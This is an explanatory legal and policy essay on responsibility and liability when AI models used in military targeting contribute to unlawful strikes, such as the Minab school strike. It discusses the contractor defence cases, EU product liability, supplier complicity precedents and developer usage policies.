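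On the reported facts, Minab is a poor example of a responsibility gap. The former officials O'Connor cites say the AI systems largely did what they were programmed to do, while the people may have been unable to keep up. Anyone can foresee that old data will produce bad targets. The difficulty is dividing blame among many people who each contributed a little, which is a more familiar problem. This assessment could change if the records show that a model misread current information in a way nobody had reason to expect.

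A trial is unlikely. Neither the United States nor Iran has joined the International Criminal Court, so the court could normally act only if Iran accepted its jurisdiction or the UN Security Council, where the United States has a veto, referred the case. That leaves the American military to prosecute its own members. After its aircraft destroyed a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015, killing 42 people according to Médecins Sans Frontières, it disciplined 16 people and charged none. The general who presented the findings said that the term "war crimes" usually refers to intentional acts.

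The Pentagon began its inquiry into the Minab strike in March and has interviewed service members involved. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relays a CNN report that the military delayed a related intelligence review. Lawmakers demanded the inquiry's findings on 13 July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) cites an October Bloomberg story that the report had been nearly finished for months and that Hegseth's advisers had told staff it would not be released until after the 3 November elections at the earliest. The Pentagon does not appear to have published the report by early December.

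Central Command has tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). Software is good at finding records that nobody has checked for years. But if CNN's report is right, the systems were already issuing warnings, so another alert will help only if someone must resolve it before the attack can go ahead.

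### The records an investigator would need

To assign responsibility for Minab, or for any attack like it, an investigator would have to reconstruct what each person and each program contributed. That would take at least these records:

- **The target file:** where each fact about the building came from, who last checked it and when, and whether anyone had compared it with a list of protected sites.
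- **The warnings:** which screens displayed them, who dismissed them and what reason that person gave.
- **The software:** the exact version of Maven and of every model in it, with the settings, the inputs and the saved outputs.
- **The approvals:** who approved the target, at what time, how long they spent on it, what information they had in front of them, and what the lawyers advised.
- **The orders:** who set the pace of target production, who decided how many people would check the results, and who objected.
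- **The tests and legal reviews:** what error rates the military had measured beforehand, and which commanders had received the figures.
- **The messages after the first strike:** when reports about a school reached someone who could stop the next one.

The saved outputs matter especially for a language model because its answers vary, so running the prompt again may not show what the officer read that morning. With the original version of the model, an investigator could run the prompt a thousand times and count how often the summary left out the warning. A high count would point to a fault that testing should have caught, while a single omission would make it harder to blame the testers.

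For Claude, this depends on whether anyone kept the version that was in Maven on 28 February. The department has not said publicly whether it preserved a copy or the logs when it removed Anthropic's products. Anthropic never had the prompts, so it cannot supply them. The department and its contractors hold the evidence, and they would also be the subjects of an investigation. An outside inspector would therefore need access to their systems and a way to tell whether anyone had altered the logs.

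The Senate committee's draft defence act would require autonomous weapons to record how they selected their targets. Maven recommends targets for people to approve, so it might not count as an autonomous weapon, and the requirement might then not cover an attack like the one on Minab.

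## Can a developer be held liable for what a military does with its model?

The United States has not agreed to let people sue it over its armed forces' combat activities, so the families of the children who died in Minab would probably get nothing from it in an American court. A developer has no immunity of its own, so if its model contributed to an unlawful attack, victims could sue it for damages and a prosecutor could charge its executives as accomplices. Both would be difficult, because American courts have usually dismissed suits against weapons makers, and a supplier is an accomplice only if it knew enough about the crime. But the Supreme Court narrowed military contractors' protection from lawsuits in April 2026, and the remaining protection fits a general-purpose model poorly.

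### The government contractor defence

In 1983, David Boyle, a Marine helicopter copilot, survived a crash off the coast of Virginia but drowned because he could not get out of the helicopter. His father sued its manufacturer, arguing that the escape hatch opened outward, so water pressure held it shut. A jury awarded him $725,000.

In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), Justice Antonin Scalia wrote for a majority of five that state law cannot make a contractor pay for a design defect in military equipment if three conditions hold:

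1. The United States approved reasonably precise specifications.
2. The equipment conformed to them.
3. The supplier warned the United States about any dangers that the supplier knew of and the government did not.

Nobody can sue the government for choosing one design over another, and Scalia did not want people to challenge the same choice by suing the contractor. The first two conditions ensure that an official, and not only the contractor, considered the feature in question. Without the third, a manufacturer would have an incentive to hide a danger, because reporting it might lose the contract and hiding it would not make the manufacturer liable.

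Scalia also wrote that the defence does not apply if an official orders stock helicopters by model number and they happen to have hatches that open outward, because the government has no significant interest in that feature. Justice William Brennan dissented because he thought even the approval of a specification might be "no more than a rubber stamp" from an official who never noticed the defect.

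### Does the defence fit a general-purpose model?

A commercial language model looks a lot like the stock helicopter. The developer designed it for everyone, and no official specified how it should rank targets. A precise specification may not be possible, because developers cannot list everything a model will do. Other contractors have lost the defence because their specifications were vague. Judge Jerry Smith, writing for a federal appeals court, let victims of Hurricane Katrina's floods pursue claims against an engineering firm because the Army's specifications for its work "were not reasonably precise".

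A developer has two reasonable replies. The first is that the department tests each new Claude model before approving it. The second draws on a 1993 case about replacement parts for a military aircraft, in which Judge Jon Newman's court held that the defence applies when the government buys a part knowing about its defect, even if it never approved the design with that knowledge. A department that had read a developer's warnings and kept ordering the model would be in a similar position. But this protects the developer only against claims about flaws the department knew of, not flaws its tests missed.

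The second reply is that the government sometimes does dictate a feature. If the department told a developer to train a model that rarely refuses, and the harm happened because the model did not refuse, the missing refusal would be much like the hatch in Boyle. A developer therefore has a better defence the more closely it followed the military's instructions. This is a problem for anyone who hopes liability will encourage developers to resist unsafe instructions.

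How the developer delivers the model also matters. *Boyle* was about equipment, though the Congressional Research Service's *Tort Suits Against Federal Contractors* notes that some lower courts extended it to services. A copy of the weights on the military's servers resembles equipment, while access to a model in the developer's cloud looks more like a service.

### Harm in combat

Four years after *Boyle*, a federal appeals court gave weapons makers much broader protection in *Koohi v. United States* (1992). After the USS *Vincennes* shot down an airliner, relatives of some passengers sued the United States for negligence and the makers of the ship's Aegis system for design defects. Judge Stephen Reinhardt held that courts could in principle review such an attack, but that the United States was immune because Congress had kept the government's immunity for combatant activities "during time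 of war", whether or not war had been declared.

The Aegis makers had no immunity, but Reinhardt held that federal law displaced the claims against them too. He reasoned that nobody owes a duty of reasonable care in wartime to the targets of authorised military force, so neither the Navy nor its suppliers owed one to the passengers. This rule does not depend on specifications or warnings, so it would protect the maker of a stock product.

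In *Bentzlin v. Hughes Aircraft* (1993), the families of American marines killed by a Maverick missile in the Gulf War sued its manufacturer. The company argued that the case raised political questions, that a trial would expose state secrets and that federal law displaced the claims. The judge dismissed the suit, even though the marines were not enemy forces.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026) puts these results in doubt. In 2016 a Taliban operative who worked for a Fluor subcontractor blew himself up at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan, killing five people. Winston Hencely, a soldier who had confronted him, suffered a fractured skull and brain injuries. The Army had required Fluor to hire Afghans and had cleared this man despite his past with the Taliban, but it had also told Fluor to supervise him. Hencely sued Fluor for failing to do so.

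Lower courts dismissed the suit because the harm arose from combat operations under military command. The Supreme Court revived it by six votes to three. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that federal law might displace a claim about the military's own decisions in battle, but not a claim about contractor conduct that the military neither ordered nor authorised.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor* (2026), the decision also overturned the tests that two other appeals courts had used. Thomas did not mention *Koohi*, which comes from the appeals court that covers California, where Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are based. A judge there could still follow *Koohi*, because it rests partly on the absence of any duty to the victims. But if a developer trained a model badly and no official asked for the flaw, it is hard to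 call the training the military's decision. *Koohi* now looks strongest in cases that are really about the decision to fire.

Reinhardt also relied on the facts that the airliner had left an airport shared with the Iranian military, was flying near a combat zone, and had not identified itself to the ship as civilian. None of this reasoning applies easily to a school.

Justice Samuel Alito's dissent in *Hencely* warned that, because the military cannot be a defendant, a contractor that shares the blame with it may have to pay all the compensation under some states' rules. A developer that was one-tenth at fault could then owe the full amount. Alito also pointed out that the court might have to apply the law of the country where the harm occurred, and that both sides might demand secret documents. Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026) predicted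 that defence contractors would reconsider their prices and the risks they accept.

### Who pays if the developer loses

The US government can agree in advance to cover a supplier's losses. Public Law 85-804, passed in 1958, lets defence agencies indemnify contractors against risks that the contract defines as "unusually hazardous or nuclear". Under the standard clause, the government pays whatever part of injured people's claims insurance does not cover. Missile propellants are a typical unusually hazardous risk. A developer could argue that an unpredictable model controlling a weapon is one too, but this would require it to describe its own product as extremely dangerous.

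The AI contracts released so far are too heavily redacted to show whether any developer has such a clause. Without one, a company is unlikely to get the government to reimburse it later. The manufacturers of Agent Orange, a herbicide the American military sprayed in Vietnam, settled with sick veterans for $180 million in 1984. Two of them sought reimbursement from the government for their share, but the Supreme Court ruled against them in 1996, even though the government had used the Defense Production Act to make them produce the herbicide.

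### European law

The European Union's AI Act does not apply to AI systems that companies or governments supply or use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If a company also sells the same system to civilians, the act covers the civilian use. So a developer may have to document and test the general-purpose model it supplies to European office workers, while the act does not cover an army's use of a version made only for the military. Even where the act applies, it relies mainly on regulators and fines, and gives an injured person no right to compensation.

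The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of carelessness. It has no general exclusion for military products. But a victim of an air strike outside Europe may find that European law does not govern the claim. Even if it does, the victim would have to show that the model was defective. In most EU countries, the developer can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. AI developers could try to use this defence because nobody fully understands their models.

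### When a supplier becomes an accomplice

A supplier's criminal liability depends on what it knew. In March 1946 a British military court in Hamburg tried three men from Tesch & Stabenow, a firm that sold the pesticide Zyklon B. The product was ordinarily used to kill lice and other vermin, but the SS also used it to murder people at Auschwitz. The prosecution had to prove that the accused knew this. The court convicted the owner, Bruno Tesch, and his deputy, Karl Weinbacher, who were both hanged.

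The court acquitted the firm's technician, Joachim Drosihn. Its legal adviser had explained that even if Drosihn knew what the gas was for, he was not guilty unless he could influence or prevent its supply. An AI researcher who objects to a military contract but has no say over it is in roughly Drosihn's position, but a chief executive is not.

The Dutch businessman Frans van Anraat sold Saddam Hussein's Iraq thiodiglycol, a chemical used in dyeing textiles and making mustard gas. Dutch courts convicted him of complicity in war crimes and eventually sentenced him to sixteen and a half years in prison. They acquitted him of complicity in genocide because the prosecution had not proved that he knew of any genocidal intent. Under Dutch law, a person who knowingly accepts a considerable chance of a result counts as intending it, which makes it easier to convict a supplier who avoids asking how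 a buyer will use the product.

Other courts apply different standards for accomplices. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia required that an accomplice contribute substantially to the crime and know that the contribution would assist it. The Rome Statute generally requires the accomplice to act "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime, a requirement that a company interested only in being paid would rarely meet. The International Criminal Court also tries only individuals, so it could charge an executive but not Anthropic or OpenAI.

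Supplying a model that makes mistakes is a much weaker basis for complicity than supplying Tesch's gas or van Anraat's thiodiglycol, which went to customers who meant to commit atrocities. A developer may expect 1 in 100 target recommendations to be wrong, but if the officers who act on those errors commit no crime, there is no crime for the developer to be complicit in. The developer's risk grows if it keeps supplying updates for the same work after learning that a customer is using the model to deliberately attack civilians, or while repeatedly ignoring warnings about such attacks.

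Victims have also lost one way to bring such claims in civil court. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe* (2026), members of the Falun Gong religious movement alleged that Cisco had built surveillance technology that helped the Chinese government find and torture them. They relied on the Alien Tort Statute of 1789, which lets federal courts hear certain claims by foreigners over breaches of international law. In June, a six-justice majority held that courts may not create new claims under that statute, so nobody can be liable under it for aiding such breaches. The majority also held that the Torture Victim Protection Act does not cover people who only aid torture.

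In 2024 a jury awarded three men $42 million from CACI, an American military contractor, over their torture at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Fallout from Cisco in Human Rights Cases, Part I* (2026) reports that an appeals court upheld the verdict in March but threw it out in August because of *Cisco*. The *Cisco* ruling does not affect criminal prosecutions, foreign courts or claims under state law, which the plaintiffs in that case are still pursuing. For a foreign victim of an AI-assisted attack, an ordinary negligence claim may be the only one left in an American court, which makes *Hencely* more important.

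### What a usage policy does to responsibility

A ban on autonomous weapons in a usage policy can help or hurt the developer, depending on who relies on it.

A victim's lawyer could use the policy as evidence that the developer foresaw the harm. A company that forbids a use because its model might kill the wrong people cannot easily claim that it did not foresee such deaths.

The developer would present the same text as a warning. Opinio Juris reports that Amodei wanted the use of Claude to be based on what it can "reliably and responsibly do", which puts the buyer on notice that other uses are unsafe. This helps the developer meet the third condition in *Boyle* and supports the argument that the military knew about the flaw and went ahead. But a general statement that models are unreliable is a poor substitute for specific results. If the developer knows that its model confuses light aircraft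 with drones at dusk, it should tell the buyer.

A policy can also shift blame to a customer that breaks it. This is partly fair, because a military that ignores a clear limit has made its own choice. But the policy does not bind the people the weapon kills, who never agreed to give up a claim against anyone. Allison-Hope and Levine (2026) argue in *AI and the Dangerous Fiction of ‘All Lawful Use’* that a developer's responsibility goes beyond deciding whether to sell and writing terms of use. They cite the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, a non-binding standard, and want companies to investigate foreseeable harm and limit what their products can do. That seems right for a developer that can still influence the system, but less helpful for one that has already delivered its weights to a closed network.

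A developer that cannot see how its model is used is also less likely to know about a crime committed with it, and a person who really does not know about a crime is not an accomplice to it. Anthropic could not read the department's prompts. OpenAI runs its own classifiers, so it has a better chance of stopping a forbidden use, but it would also have less excuse for doing nothing if it noticed one.

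This gives developers a bad incentive to reduce their legal risk by arranging to see less. Courts can partly counter it with the doctrine of wilful blindness, which treats people as knowing a fact if they strongly suspected it and deliberately avoided confirming it. The doctrine would probably not cover Anthropic, since the military had its own security reasons for keeping the prompts secret. It might cover a company that asked for its access to be removed after hearing about an unlawful attack.

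### "Any lawful use" and compelled supply

A developer that accepts "any lawful use" agrees to supply its model for every lawful purpose, including those for which it believes the model is unsafe. This does not include war crimes, which are unlawful. The developer can still protect itself legally by telling the government frankly about the model's flaws. The warning protects it less from moral blame, because it could have refused to sell the model.

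A developer that the government forces to supply its model is in a better position on both counts. Under the Defense Production Act as it stood in February, nobody could be held liable for damages or penalties resulting from compliance with an order under the act. It is uncertain how far this protects a company from claims by people its product injures, and the Agent Orange settlement suggests that a company should not rely on it too heavily. A compelled developer also still has some duties, such as disclosing what it knows, because staying silent would be its own choice.

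An American tribunal in Nuremberg made a similar distinction in the 1947 trial of the German industrialist Friedrich Flick. It accepted that most of the defendants had used forced labour under pressure from a government that set production quotas and assigned the workers. But it rejected that defence for Flick and his colleague Bernhard Weiss, who had sought a larger quota and more prisoners to meet it. By the same reasoning, a developer that lobbied for a dangerous contract could not later claim government pressure as a defence.

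### A defect the developer knew about and hid

Suppose a developer's tests show that its model often mistakes light aircraft for drones at dusk, but the developer tells nobody. An air base's gun that relies on the model then shoots down a light aircraft, killing four people.

The contractor defence fails because the developer knew of a danger that the government did not. *Hencely* also favours the families, since no official authorised the concealment. If the base was not in combat, the families would have a strong claim, provided they could obtain the test results. If it was in combat, the developer would cite *Koohi*, and the outcome would be uncertain. The government could also sue for up to three times its losses if the company had lied to get paid. Prosecutors would more likely charge executives with fraud than with complicity in a war crime, because nobody at the base committed one.

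The developer deserves most of the moral blame. The commander could have restricted the gun's use at dusk but had no reason to. The military shares the blame only if its own tests should have revealed the problem.

### A use the contract forbade

Suppose instead that the developer bans fully autonomous attacks on people, but the military has an integrator connect the model to a weapon that carries out such attacks. The weapon kills a family, and the developer finds out from a journalist.

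The developer did not know about the prohibited use, so it is not an accomplice. A negligence claim against it would also be weak. Some states hold manufacturers liable for misuse they could foresee, and the ban proves that this developer foresaw it, but a clear warning to an expert buyer is usually a good defense, and the military chose to ignore the warning. The developer could end the contract or sue for breach, but neither would compensate the family. The integrator is more likely to be liable if it knew about the ban, although it could invoke *Boyle* if the military had specified the connection precisely.

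Morally, the responsibility lies with the officials who ordered the forbidden use and, to a lesser extent, with the integrator. But if the developer keeps delivering new versions for that weapon after the journalist calls, it can no longer say the use is against its will.

### An operator who approved without checking

In the last case, a model puts a family's house on a target list because it overlooked a note that the militants had moved out. An officer approves the strike after 20 seconds without opening the file. The usage policy allows all this because a person made the decision.

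The officer may face discipline or, less probably, a charge of negligent homicide. The government is immune from the family's suit. The developer would argue that the approval was the military's own decision and that this decision, not the list, caused the deaths. A court might well agree. The family's best reply is that they are suing over the model's faulty summary, which no official chose. *Koohi* could still defeat that claim, and the records the family needs are probably secret.

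Morally, the officer is mainly to blame if there was time to open the file, but if the commanders set a pace that made this impossible, they are mainly to blame. The developer is also partly to blame if it knew how its customer worked, because a company that relies on human approval as its safeguard ought to care whether that approval is meaningful. OpenAI's published clause on weapons sets no minimum time for review, and Anthropic's restriction is not known to have set one either.

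### Proposals to change the law

The Congressional Research Service lists several ways Congress could respond to *Hencely*. Congress could leave the matter to the courts, bar suits over combat even against contractors that broke their instructions, protect only contractors that followed specific commands, or stop contractors from using the combat exception. For AI developers, protecting only those that followed specific commands seems the most sensible option, because they could still be held liable for flaws that no command required.

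Congress has a precedent in its law on atomic weapons tests, which turns certain radiation claims against contractors into claims against the United States. Under a similar law for military AI, victims would not have to separate the developer's fault from the integrator's. But the law would help them only if Congress also waived the government's immunity for combat. Without that waiver, victims would lose claims they might have won against the companies and would be unable to sue the government instead.

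A draft rule from the General Services Administration, which buys for civilian agencies, would give developers less control over their models. According to Allison-Hope and Levine, it would require AI suppliers to grant the government an "irrevocable" licence for any lawful purpose. If the Pentagon adopted the same term, a developer that learned of a dangerous but lawful use would have no right to withdraw the model, and it would be harder to blame the developer for the consequences.
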